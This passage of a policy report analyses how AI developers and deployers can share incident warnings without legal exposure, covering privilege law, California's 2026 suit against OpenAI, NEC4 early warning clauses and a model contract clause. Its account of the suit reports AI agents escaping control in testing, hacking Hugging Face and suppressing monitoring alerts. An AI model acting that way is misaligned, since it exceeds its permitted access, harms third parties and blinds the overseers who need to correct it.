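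The privilege covers reports that the hospital prepares for the organisation and its own analysis of what went wrong. Patients' lawyers can't obtain this material, civil courts can't admit it and licensing boards can't use it to discipline a doctor. A criminal court can obtain it only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime that the prosecution could not reasonably get elsewhere. Anyone who discloses the material without permission risks a fine. The hospital may not penalise an employee for reporting in good faith.

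The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or anything else the hospital collected separately. Sending a copy to the patient safety organisation does not change that. If a nurse gives ten times the prescribed dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that shows the dose, but not the staff's discussion of why the pump was easy to set wrongly.

Hospitals and patients have gone to court over which reports are protected. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a patient's family sought incident reports that the hospital had placed in its protected system. The Florida Supreme Court ordered disclosure, partly because state law already required hospitals to keep such reports. The federal health department had similarly advised in 2016 that documents a hospital prepares to meet an outside legal obligation are not protected. An equivalent law for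 AI would probably protect a developer's voluntary near-miss notices but not its compulsory reports under the AI Act, so firms would need to keep the two separate from the start.

The regulations allow a hospital to give protected material about a medical device to its manufacturer, much as a deployer might warn a developer, if the manufacturer must itself report safety problems to the Food and Drug Administration. The material generally stays privileged afterwards. The insurer and its supplier have no such route and no patient safety organisation. Doctors must also keep medical records whether or not anything goes wrong, while a deployer may have no duty to keep an agent's logs. A privilege that relied on "the record" to inform victims could therefore leave them with no information.

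### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closer to protecting direct warnings between American companies. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* explains that the act encourages private companies to voluntarily share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the federal government and each other. An indicator is information that helps identify an attack or a security weakness, such as an address the attacker used or a method of getting past a control.

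- Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act, or for monitoring its own systems to find one. According to CNA, such monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules.
- Competitors do not break antitrust law merely by exchanging indicators or helping each other to stop an attack. This would matter more between two rival developers than between a developer and its customer.
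- Federal and state authorities may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, and this includes enforcement action.
- A company that shares with the federal government does not give up any privilege it had. The Act contains no matching assurance for a company that shares with another company.

The liability rule protects the sharing of a warning, not the event it describes. Hugging Face could send OpenAI the traces of the July intrusion without fear of being sued for sending them. But if its customers sued over the weaknesses that let the agents in, the Act would give it no defence.

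It also covers attacks much better than malfunctions. A deployer that warns its developer about a new kind of prompt injection is probably sharing a threat indicator. A warning about the insurer's 40 duplicates falls outside the Act because nobody was trying to breach a system, and so does a warning that an email-sorting tool has become less accurate. If an insurer doesn't yet know whether an attacker caused an odd payment, it also doesn't know whether the Act protects its warning.

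Firms also cannot count on the Act lasting. Congress gave it a ten-year term, and it expired during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. A stopgap revived it until the end of January 2026, and the defence bill of December 2025 left out a longer renewal, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Protections Set To Advance In Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since then. In September 2026, Congress passed another stopgap that kept the Act in force until 11 December.

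The House has approved a ten-year extension of the Act in its new defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep the extension. The Senate had failed in July to start debate on its own version of the bill. On 23 November, 18 days before the deadline, Congress had still not passed a longer-term renewal. The Act's sunset clause continues its protections for information that companies shared while it was in force. A warning sent on 10 December 2026 therefore stays protected even if the Act lapses, but one sent on 12 December is protected only if Congress renews the Act in time.

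The government has also opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says companies should still consider liability and confidentiality before taking part. Like the Act, Gold Eagle deals with security weaknesses, and it would not receive the insurer's notice.

### Repairs and settlement talks as evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence helps firms that make repairs after a failure, whatever its cause. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier harm less likely, the injured party can't use that measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. A court may still admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the defendant denies it.

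Rule 407 excludes evidence of a repair only if the repair came after the harm. Suppose the insurer loses money on 3 March and the developer switches it back to the old version of the model on 10 March. The insurer can't cite the switch as proof that the update was negligent. But if another customer, still on the new version, loses money on 20 March, it can use the switch to show that the developer knew of the fault and left it in place. A developer that fixes the problem only for the customer who complained, without telling the others, therefore weakens its legal position against them.

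The rule protects less than firms may expect. Many courts apply it only to the repair, not to the investigation that led to it, so the developer's test results may be admitted as evidence even though the rollback is not. State courts use their own rules. California's is similar, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that it does not apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness.

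Rule 408 bars either side from using settlement offers, or statements made while negotiating, to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. The rule applies only once there is a dispute, and an early warning normally comes before that. When the insurer writes on 6 March that it has seen 40 duplicates, it is not claiming anything. When it asks for $60,000 in April and the developer disputes the claim but offers $20,000, the rule protects the offer but not the message of 6 March, which was not part of the negotiation. Rule 408 also limits only what a court admits as evidence, so an outsider such as the policyholder may still be able to obtain the letters.

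Under the English "without prejudice" rule, neither side can later cite as an admission what the other said in a genuine attempt to settle a dispute. Labelling a letter "without prejudice" does not protect it if there is no dispute. In *Bradford & Bingley v Rashid* (2006), the House of Lords admitted letters that acknowledged a borrower's debt and sought easier terms, because nobody disputed that he owed the money. An insurer that wrote "without prejudice: our prompt may be at fault" before any disagreement had arisen would face the same difficulty. Once there is a real dispute, English protection is wider than the American rule in one respect, because the House of Lords held in *Rush & Tompkins v Greater London Council* that a third party in related litigation could not obtain the settlement correspondence.

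### What happens when lawyers run the investigation

Firms that can't rely on these rules often turn to their lawyers. In most legal systems, a client can withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. American courts also protect "work product", the documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. So after a cyberattack, a company commonly has an outside law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping that their findings will be protected as part of the legal work.

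Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied the consequences of legal privilege in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article based on more than 60 interviews with people in the incident response industry. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client's staff and restricted who inside the company could see the conclusions. Some avoided a written report. As a result, the people responsible for preventing the next attack might never read the findings on how the last one happened.

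The interviews document people's habits and the reasons they gave for them, but cannot show how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. Still, the lawyers had reason to be cautious. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its 2019 data breach. The bank had already been using the same investigators before the breach, and the court concluded that it would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Sharing it so widely made the report more useful but harder to present as legal work.

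An AI investigation between two firms is even more exposed. Giving a lawyer's advice to an outsider normally ends the client's privilege. Work-product protection can survive such sharing, but not if the recipient is an adversary, and a supplier that may have to pay $60,000 looks like one. So the developer's lawyers may let its engineers rerun the 40 claims on both versions of the model but have them report the result only by telephone. The insurer receives an email saying the issue is resolved and does not learn whether its prompt worked only with the old model.

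### The US task force in October and November 2026

Enforcement relief does not require secrecy, and the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began promoting it in November 2026. Its leaders had taken a much harsher tone in October, warning AI companies that delayed notification, inadequate repairs and a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. He also told developers whose products hack other organisations' websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). In the same interview he asked for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the industry, but did not explain how a company could be candid without risking enforcement.

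The task force discussed legal relief at its meeting on 12 November, but press accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had called on agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to get AI companies to report serious incidents. A Reuters report on CNA instead quotes the administration's statement on the meeting. For AI developers, the statement described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The discussion of reporting "without fear of legal consequences" concerned providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

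The statement is better evidence than an anonymous summary, and another account supports it. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. He quotes a passage about organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place". That describes the victims of attacks, so the relief is most likely meant for them. A developer could benefit if attackers broke into its own systems, but probably not if its agent broke into someone else's.

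On this reading, the November position does not reverse the October one. The task force wants a bank attacked by an agent to speak freely, and still expects the agent's developer to answer for the attack. A bank could then tell a developer about an intrusion with less fear that its own regulator would fine it for weak security, but the developer would have no similar assurance when warning the bank. A bank whose own agent, running on a developer's model, attacked a third party could be protected like the attacked bank or held responsible like the developer.

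So far this is only advice to agencies. Before relying on it, a company's lawyers would want a regulator to publish terms stating which events qualify, the reporting deadline and the conditions. Relief from federal regulators would also not prevent private lawsuits or action by state authorities, one of which acted four days after the meeting.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance. It is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits and court orders to change the company's practices. No court has ruled on these claims.

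Much of California's case against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The state uses this admission as proof of "alarming gaps" in monitoring, though a company may think it helpful because it shows that nobody concealed anything. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and to its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

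The complaint also relies on what OpenAI told the state privately. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that company officials told Bonta's office that OpenAI had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. The company had publicly reported 27 occasions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, so the state learned of at least 53 more from OpenAI itself. The count is OpenAI's own, and many of the events may have harmed nobody.

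None of the four protections blocked the state. OpenAI had published its technical report, which ended any confidentiality. No use restriction stopped the Attorney General from citing what company officials told his office, and the federal task force's advice did not bind him. California's exemption from public-records requests did not protect OpenAI either, since officials had not treated the breach as reportable.

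The record only partly supports the view that candour got OpenAI sued, though other developers' lawyers may well say so. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by staying silent. The state also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. According to Smalley, it alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

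The unpublished incidents, of which there were at least 53, are the harder problem for anyone who wants voluntary reporting. Without OpenAI's answer, the state might never have learned how many there were, and the number now appears in the complaint. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, and the orders and surrendered profits could cost far more. The number of incidents could matter most as evidence of a pattern, and the best such evidence is a company's most complete internal list of near misses.

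Notices to affected parties can also end up in a lawsuit. On 12 November several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the false tip to the Philadelphia police as an example, citing news coverage. Anthropic had notified the police 36 days before the suit. A confidentiality agreement between developers and deployers would not have prevented this, because the police were free to speak, as they should be.

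In the week the state sued, Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended wider incident reporting to government. The recommendations listed by Jefferson Public Radio would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, but none would restrict how the state may use a company's own reports. California may therefore ask developers to report more near misses while its Attorney General's suit shows them that the near misses they admit can be used against them. A rule that let the state use reports of actual harm in court, but not voluntary near-miss reports, would ease that conflict. The state would still have subpoenas, audits and the underlying logs.

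### Should affected third parties see the facts?

Some people would go further and shield the facts as well as the report. Their best argument is that secrecy could protect people whom the fault has not yet reached. Suppose the insurer's agent refuses five valid claims a day, and full secrecy would make both firms candid enough to fix it in 10 days instead of 30. The agent would then refuse 50 valid claims instead of 150. Those 50 policyholders would find it harder to prove what had happened, but if the firms had stayed silent, they would have had no warning to use as evidence anyway. The Danish aviation regulator's experience gives this argument some support, since the number of reports halved when the public could read them.

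But the 50 policyholders never agreed to that exchange. One may still have a hole in her roof, and she needs to know that a machine wrongly refused her claim, whether or not she ever sues. Shielding facts would also reward a firm for moving its worst evidence into the protected channel. And the argument for shielding them depends on firms not having the facts without the warning. That is true of a manager's guess, but the insurer has the payment logs whether or not it writes to anyone, so hiding them would do the policyholder great harm and probably make firms little more candid.

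The usual compromise is to protect the analysis and never the underlying facts. The hospital law works this way, and so does ordinary legal privilege. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company could withhold what its employees told its lawyers, but that the other side could still question the same employees about what had happened. For the insurer, the division might look like this:

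| Item | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Payment logs, the prompt and its edits, the model version and the update's date | Fact. Available to the policyholder through the court |
| The date when each firm first noticed the problem | Fact. A witness must answer, even if the notice itself stays private |
| "We think our prompt may be at fault" | Analysis. Protected |
| Results of running the 40 claims on both versions | Disputed. Either disclose them, or keep the old version so that someone else can repeat the test |

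The second row shows the limit of any such rule. A firm that fears a plaintiff learning what it knew, and when, still has to answer questions about it. The rule does let the firm speculate in writing about its own mistakes. Lawyers are quickest to delete that speculation from a warning, but it is the part that the engineers receiving the warning most need.

The last row is specific to AI. When a bridge fails, the steel remains for another expert to examine, but a developer can retire the old version of a model and leave nobody able to check the developer's analysis. A developer that wants its analysis protected should have to keep that version and the logs.

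Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose a similar bargain for cyberattacks. Investigations would be confidential whether or not a lawyer ran them, and in return companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. The analysis is necessary because raw facts can be useless to the person they concern. A policyholder whose roof claim was wrongly refused will not find the entries about it in 40,000 lines of tool logs. The insurer should also have to tell her, in a short statement, that an AI system refused her claim, between which dates the system was making this error, and how to get a person to review the claim.

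## Agreeing a fix without settling who is liable: contract terms

A developer and an insurer may have protected their messages but still have no plan for when the agent starts approving duplicate payments. They have to decide whether to restore the old version of the model, who will check payments in the meantime and who will pay for the extra staff. Neither firm will know at that point who is at fault, and if they have to settle that first, the agent will go on approving duplicates while they argue. A contract can let them decide what to do within hours and settle who pays once they have evidence. Some British construction contracts have worked this way since 1993.

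### The early warning clause in NEC4

NEC4 is the 2017 edition of the New Engineering Contract, a family of standard contracts that the Institution of Civil Engineers developed. In the main version, the client appoints a project manager to run the contract and deal with the contractor on its behalf. Clause 15 requires the project manager and the contractor to warn each other. *NEC101* (Campbell and Gerrard, 2025) and Local Government Lawyer describe the steps.

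1. Either of them becomes aware of a matter that could raise the price, delay the work or impair how the finished works perform. They must notify the other, even if the problem may never happen.
2. The warning goes in writing, separately from any other message, so nobody can bury it in the minutes of a meeting. It describes the matter and need not name a cause.
3. The project manager enters it in the Early Warning Register, a running list of problems and the agreed responses.
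4. Either of them can instruct the other to attend an early warning meeting. Everyone there must propose ways to avoid or reduce the problem, and then decide who will do what.
5. The project manager updates the register within a week. If a decision changes the work, the formal instruction goes out at the same time.

Guides to the contract disagree about whether the recipient of an early warning must reply. *Early warnings* says the recipient should respond within the contract's normal reply period, while Campbell and Gerrard say no reply is needed because the meeting and the register take its place.

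The early warning process does not settle who pays. According to NEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the two sides use the system to manage risks to cost, time and quality, "whoever carries those cost risks". The planning consultant Hide (2024), in *A Positive Approach to Early Warnings*, says the meeting should not focus on liability, since the rest of the contract settles it. Even so, a project manager who agrees to a contractor's plan may seem to have taken over the risk. Crossrail, which built a new railway under London, amended its contracts to rule this out. A developer that approves an insurer's rewritten prompt would want the same assurance.

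The contractor also has a financial reason to give early warning. Under NEC4, a "compensation event" is something that raises the contractor's costs but is at the client's risk, such as a late design change. CECA's *Early Warnings and Liability for Not Notifying* (2021), a bulletin for civil engineering contractors, explains that a project manager cannot refuse compensation because the contractor gave no warning. But if an experienced contractor could have given one, the project manager calculates the compensation as if the warning had been given.

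Suppose a client's drawing puts a wall on top of a gas main. The contractor spots the clash on 1 March, when a redesign would cost £20,000, but says nothing until 1 April. By then it has built half the wall, and the correction costs £150,000. Although the mistake was the client's, the contractor receives only £20,000 and bears the other £130,000.

This rule has less force when the contractor is at fault. If the contractor had misread a correct drawing, the client would owe it nothing for the wall, so there would be no compensation to reduce. Contracts that reimburse the contractor's actual costs add another sanction by letting the project manager refuse any cost that arose only because the contractor gave no warning. The rule is also one-sided. NEC, the organisation behind the contracts, notes that a project manager who fails to warn simply deprives the client of the chance to limit the damage.

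### What happened when people used it

The fullest figures come from Crossrail. Smith (2018), a commercial manager on the client's side, analysed ten of its largest contracts for a master's dissertation, *Early Warning Notice Contract Procedure*. He also interviewed five experienced people from the project managers' teams and five from the contractors'.

The ten contracts each produced between 2 and 18 warnings a week, averaging 8. Smith estimated that a weekly meeting of two to three hours could deal properly with about four new warnings, and seven of the contracts exceeded that. Contractors sent 82% of the warnings. Nine of the ten interviewees said people used warnings to protect a commercial position, and seven said people sent them about insignificant matters.

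Crossrail hardly ever used the sanction that seems to have driven all this. Project managers applied it to 57 of 27,421 compensation events (0.21%), and 46 of those 57 were worth less than £50,000. Smith concludes that the threat was enough to change behaviour. Contractors may also have warned about so much that project managers rarely had grounds to apply the sanction. Six of the ten interviewees thought the sanctions did harm, but half thought removing them would be a mistake unless something else encouraged warnings.

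Smith could not compare these contracts with similar ones that had no such clause, so the figures do not show whether the clause saved time or money. In August 2018, the month of the dissertation, Crossrail announced that it would miss its December opening, and the central section opened in May 2022. The many warnings did not keep the project on schedule, though it might have opened even later without them.

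Hide reported an interim survey result that 53% of people still met colleagues who saw the process as negative. Respondents were asked what percentage of the time they saw warnings taken badly, so the figure may be an average frequency instead of a share of people.

NEC acknowledges that a contractor has a financial incentive to notify everything. It suggests that each side should deal quietly with what it can handle alone, and notify when an effect on the project becomes likely or when the other side could help. Project managers should not penalise a contractor that followed this guidance and turned out to be wrong. Smith would go further by requiring a minimum sum to trigger a warning, capping the sanction, limiting warnings to future problems and having engineers run the process instead of commercial staff. A developer and a deployer could adopt all of these except the limit to future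 problems, because an AI error that has already happened is often the best evidence that it will happen again.

Parties have disputed whether an early warning also counts as notice of a claim for money. BCLP's *NEC, adjudication and natural justice* (2026) describes a 2026 case about a £19.8 million contract to build an operating theatre block at Maidstone Hospital. The contractor said it needed mains water by 30 October 2023 but did not get it until 20 February 2024. When it claimed in October 2025, the client replied that nobody had notified a compensation event, and that there was no early warning that could count as such a notice. An adjudicator found for the contractor, but the High Court declined to enforce the decision because he had relied on a point that neither side had argued. The court did not decide whether an early warning can double as notice of a claim. Campbell and Gerrard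 say it does not. A contractor normally has eight weeks to notify a compensation event, so one that warns promptly and then concentrates on the repair could lose its right to payment.

A dispute in Northern Ireland shows the opposite risk, that a party may gain by failing to give notice. A public housing body changed a consultant's instructions at a meeting but did not notify the change as a compensation event, as it should have. HK Legal reports that the Court of Appeal held that the housing body could not rely on the eight-week limit. In 2017 a further ruling in the same dispute allowed an assessment based on the consultant's actual costs instead of a forecast. CMS's *NEC3 compensation events* warns that this may encourage clients to delay, in breach of contract, so that they can price changes with hindsight.

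### Alliances that give up their claims

Project alliancing goes further than NEC4. The owner of a large project and the companies that build it agree to carry most of its risks together. Typically the owner reimburses the builders' costs, and they all share any saving or overspend against a target. If the two sides share equally and a project with a £100 million target costs £110 million, each side bears £5 million, whoever caused the overspend.

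Guidance from Australia's Department of Infrastructure describes participants who share risks and rewards and agree not to assign blame. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Alliance Agreement* (2025), a model contract adapted from the Australian one, commits participants to a "no-blame" culture, bars litigation and arbitration, and requires immediate notice of possible issues. It also preserves certain legal rights.

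It is unclear how far courts would enforce no-blame clauses. *Alliance contracting*, by the British law firm Hill Dickinson, finds little UK precedent on the question and says that alliances generally let participants enforce their rights only after wilful default or insolvency. The project owner also keeps more control than the language of partnership suggests. Mondaq's *Standard Project Alliance Agreements* points to a list of decisions in the Australian template that the owner can take alone. It also counts 467 uses of "Project Owner" in the template and 69 of "Owner Participant", the term for the owner as a member of the alliance.

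The evidence on how well alliances perform is mixed. The cover of *Longitudinal Study of Performance in Large Australasian Public Sector Infrastructure Alliances 2008‐2013* (Walker, Harley and Mills, 2013) carries the comment: "Without the alliance approach, we would have ended up in litigation." *In Pursuit of Additional Value* (Department of Treasury and Finance, Victoria, 2009), a study for four Australian state treasuries, compared 14 alliances with the estimates on which governments had approved them and found that final costs were well above those estimates. Low estimates could explain part of the gap, and the comparison does not show whether giving up blame produced earlier warnings.

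An alliance suits a few companies working on one expensive project. A developer with 5,000 business customers can't share profits and losses with each of them. The no-blame promise is fair in an alliance because the members share losses. If two firms copy only the promise, each loss stays with the firm that first suffers it. The duplicates cost the insurer $60,000 and the developer nothing, so a no-blame clause alone would leave the insurer paying for everything, including mistakes in the update. An alliance might still work between a developer and a large hospital group that build a system together.

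### How drug companies exchange safety reports

Drug companies have a problem closer to that of developers and deployers. One company may develop a medicine while another sells it in a different country, and each hears of side effects that the other does not. They sign *safety data exchange agreements*, which specify who sends what to whom, how fast, and who reports to the regulator. Under European guidance on drug safety, companies should have detailed agreements of this kind.

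Under American rules, a distributor that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect can report it to the company that holds the drug's approval instead of to the Food and Drug Administration, but must do so within five calendar days. The approval holder then has 15 days to report to the agency. A basic report consists of a patient, a reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the harm. Under the regulations, submitting a report is not an admission that it did, and the company may deny it.

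Developers and deployers could copy almost all of these drug company agreements. Their contracts could set a minimum list of facts to report, a deadline for passing on reports that leaves the other firm time to meet its own, and an express rule that a report is not an admission. They cannot copy the regulator who inspects drug companies and can act against one whose partner withholds reports. It is also hard to tell how many injuries the agreements prevent, because they are so common that there is no obvious comparison group of companies without them.

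### What AI developers' standard terms promise

The standard business terms of three large developers, in their 2025 versions, put most of the work on the customer.

| Terms | Notice of changes | What the customer must do | Cap on liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service | Its technical documentation promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model | Follow the usage policy, judge whether outputs suit the purpose, and warn users to check facts | Fees for the previous 12 months |
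| OpenAI's Services Agreement | It publishes shutdown dates for older models | Follow the usage policies and check outputs, with human review where appropriate | Amounts paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Google Cloud's Platform Terms of Service | It tells customers about material changes that affect them, if they have subscribed to such notices | Report unauthorised use of the account promptly | Fees for the 12 months before the event |

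The caps have exceptions, and all three companies also exclude some kinds of loss, such as lost profits. Large customers negotiate their own terms, and developers revise the standard ones, so a deployer needs to check the terms it signed.

Developers promise in their data-processing terms to report breaches of personal data without undue delay, as European law requires. None of the three sets of standard terms contains a general promise to tell customers that a model has begun to make more mistakes, or obliges customers to report such mistakes. If the insurer pays its developer $30,000 a year, the cap would limit its compensation to half of its $60,000 loss, even if it won every argument about fault.

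Customers have some protection against silent updates because developers commonly offer dated versions of a model alongside a general name that always points to the latest one. An insurer that asks for a dated version should keep getting that version until the developer retires it. A dated version would not have helped customers in 2025, when Anthropic's servers sent some requests to the wrong place, because the fault was in the systems that ran the model rather than in the model itself.

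A deployer's insurance may not cover losses above the cap in its developer's terms. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

### Where European law requires a written agreement

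Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component, including an AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The omnibus postponed this article along with the duties of deployers because they are in the same part of the Act.

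The article helps some firms that think of themselves as deployers. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a developer's model and puts it into service under its own name, the Act treats the bank as the provider, and the developer must make a written agreement with it. A bank that buys a finished tool has no right to such an agreement under this article. In either case, the Act does not decide who bears a loss or require a warning about a fault that does not affect compliance.

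Article 25(4) also lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary model contract terms. These would be a good place for an early warning clause, since a small company could then ask for one without drafting it. A separate set of model clauses covers public bodies that buy AI. A Commission-supported network of public buyers updated those clauses in 2025.

### Contracts with outside evaluators

An evaluator's contract matters because the people at risk are often outsiders, as they were in 2026 when Anthropic and its evaluation partner misunderstood each other about internet access. For training and testing agents, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving clear instructions on the scope of a task, limiting network access to approved addresses, and testing the controls before relying on them. When two organisations run a test together, their contract should state which of them does each job.

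- Before each test, one named person confirms in writing that the machines cannot reach the internet, after trying to reach it from inside. Neither organisation relies on the other's assumption.
- Either organisation can stop the test at once. The developer pays for the lost time, so that an evaluator on a fixed fee does not lose money by being careful.
- The contract names who reads the logs and how often.
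- The evaluator may tell an affected third party or an authority about an incident without the developer's consent, whatever the confidentiality clause provides.

Developers may resist the last of these because an early notice could reveal an unreleased model. The evaluator can leave out the model's name and abilities and still give the time, the addresses involved and a contact, which is enough for the recipient to search its own records.

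### A model clause

The draft below combines the parts of these contracts that transfer to AI. The hours and sums are examples for a mid-sized deployer.

| Element | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Mutual trigger | Each firm shall notify the other within 24 hours after its staff stop a second similar error by hand, after it receives a second similar complaint since an update, or after an agent acts outside its permitted tools. |
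| 2. First notice | The notice gives the model version, the dates, the number of cases and one example without personal details. It need not give a cause. |
| 3. Named contacts | Each firm keeps an engineer and a deputy within reach at all hours, with authority to order the measures in element 5. |
| 4. Joint meeting | Either firm may call a meeting within four hours of a notice. Those present decide on actions and deadlines and do not discuss liability. |
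| 5. Interim measures | Each firm takes the agreed measures in its own systems, including a return to an earlier model version. Each bears its own costs up to $10,000. Above that, they share the costs equally until they apply element 9. |
| 6. No admission | A notice or interim measure admits nothing. Neither firm may use one to prove the other's fault. Either may use a notice to prove when it gave warning. |
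| 7. Paused deadlines | Time limits on claims between the firms stop at the notice and restart 60 days after either firm ends the joint work in writing, or after 12 months if that comes first. |
| 8. Preserved evidence | Both firms keep the relevant prompts, logs and model versions for 12 months after the notice. |
| 9. Later allocation | The rest of the contract decides who bears the loss. But a firm that warned late bears any loss that a timely warning would have prevented, up to $250,000, even if another clause caps its liability at less. If both were late, they share that loss equally. |
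| 10. Exceptions | Elements 6 and 7 do not protect fraud, deliberate concealment or a refusal to carry out agreed measures. Nothing in this clause limits or delays a notice to an affected third party or an authority. |

Element 9 adapts the NEC4 rule and fixes two of its weaknesses by binding both firms and by applying even when the firm that stayed silent caused the problem. The $250,000 limit protects a small deployer from a very large bill if its silence lets a fault spread to the developer's other customers. A firm that trusts this rule should have less reason to hide its own mistake, because a prompt report costs it only what the mistake would have cost anyway.

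The restriction in element 6 has to allow for element 9, because if neither firm could ever produce the notices, nobody could show who had warned in time. The wording therefore lets a firm prove the date of a warning, but doesn't let either firm use the manager's guess about the prompt to argue over fault.

Lawyers will need to adapt element 7 to local law. In New York, an agreement to extend the time limit for suing generally works only if the firms make it after the claim has arisen, so a promise in the original contract may fail. The firms can instead attach a one-page extension form to the contract and sign it on the day of the notice. Many liability insurance policies also forbid the policyholder to admit fault or take on costs without the insurer's consent. Both firms should get that consent when they sign the contract. Element 8 may help them get it, because Trout and colleagues want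 insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims.

Developers will most likely object that they can't negotiate ten elements with each of 5,000 customers, and a firm with little bargaining power will have to accept the developer's draft. In construction, NEC's own 2026 research found that the parties with the least commercial leverage still carry a disproportionate share of the risk, and that clients do not ask for collaborative contracts consistently enough. Early warning clauses for AI may similarly depend on a few large deployers, or a public buyer, insisting on them first. Developers could then offer the same wording to everyone, with shorter deadlines for customers whose agents can spend money.

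### The insurer's warning, hour by hour

In this version of the insurer's story, the contract contains the model clause. The developer updated its AI model on Monday 23 February. It received a second similar complaint on Monday 2 March and told nobody. The insurer's clerk stopped a second duplicate on Tuesday 3 March but did not tell her manager until Friday.

| Time | What happens | Element |
| --- | --- | --- |
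| Friday 6 March, 09:00 | The clerk shows her manager 40 stopped payments | 1 |
| 10:00 | The manager notifies the developer's named engineer, leaving the cause blank. Both firms stop deleting logs | 2, 3, 8 |
| 11:00 | The engineer confirms receipt, gives the date of the update and mentions two similar complaints, without naming the customers | 1, 2 |
| 13:00 | At the joint meeting, the firms agree to return the insurer to the old version. The insurer holds all automatic payments until then | 4, 5 |
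| 15:00 | The old version is running. A second clerk starts checking the held payments | 5 |
| 17:00 | The developer warns other customers that use the model for claims or invoices | 1 |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The firms start a joint test of both versions, using both the old prompt and a rewritten one | 4, 8 |
| Saturday, 17:00 | The results are in | |
| Monday 9 March, 17:00 | The insurer finishes rechecking old payments and finds 15 duplicates worth $60,000 | 9 |

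The insurer has 40 duplicates that the new version wrongly approved. Testing only these would make the new version look worse than it is, because they were chosen for its failures. The firms therefore add 40 duplicates that the agent correctly refused after the update. The insurer runs each of the 80 claims 20 times on each version with each prompt, for a total of 6,400 runs. It uses its existing account, so no customer's file goes anywhere new.

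Suppose that with the old prompt, the old version approves 2% of the duplicates and the new version approves 31%. With the rewritten prompt, the new version also approves 2%. The old prompt worked only with the old version. Without either firm accepting blame, the insurer can adopt the rewritten prompt and later move back to the new version, with a clerk checking a sample of payments for the first few weeks.

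The firms deal with the money later. The developer's warning was due by the end of 3 March and the insurer's by the end of 4 March. Of the 15 duplicates, six went out before either warning was late, three on 4 March, when only the developer's was late, and six on 5 and 6 March, when both were. The firms agree that a timely warning would have stopped the last nine.

| Duplicates | Loss | Developer bears | Insurer bears |
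| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three, when only the developer was late | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Six, when both were late | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Six, before either was late | $24,000 | Depends on the rest of the contract | Depends on the rest of the contract |

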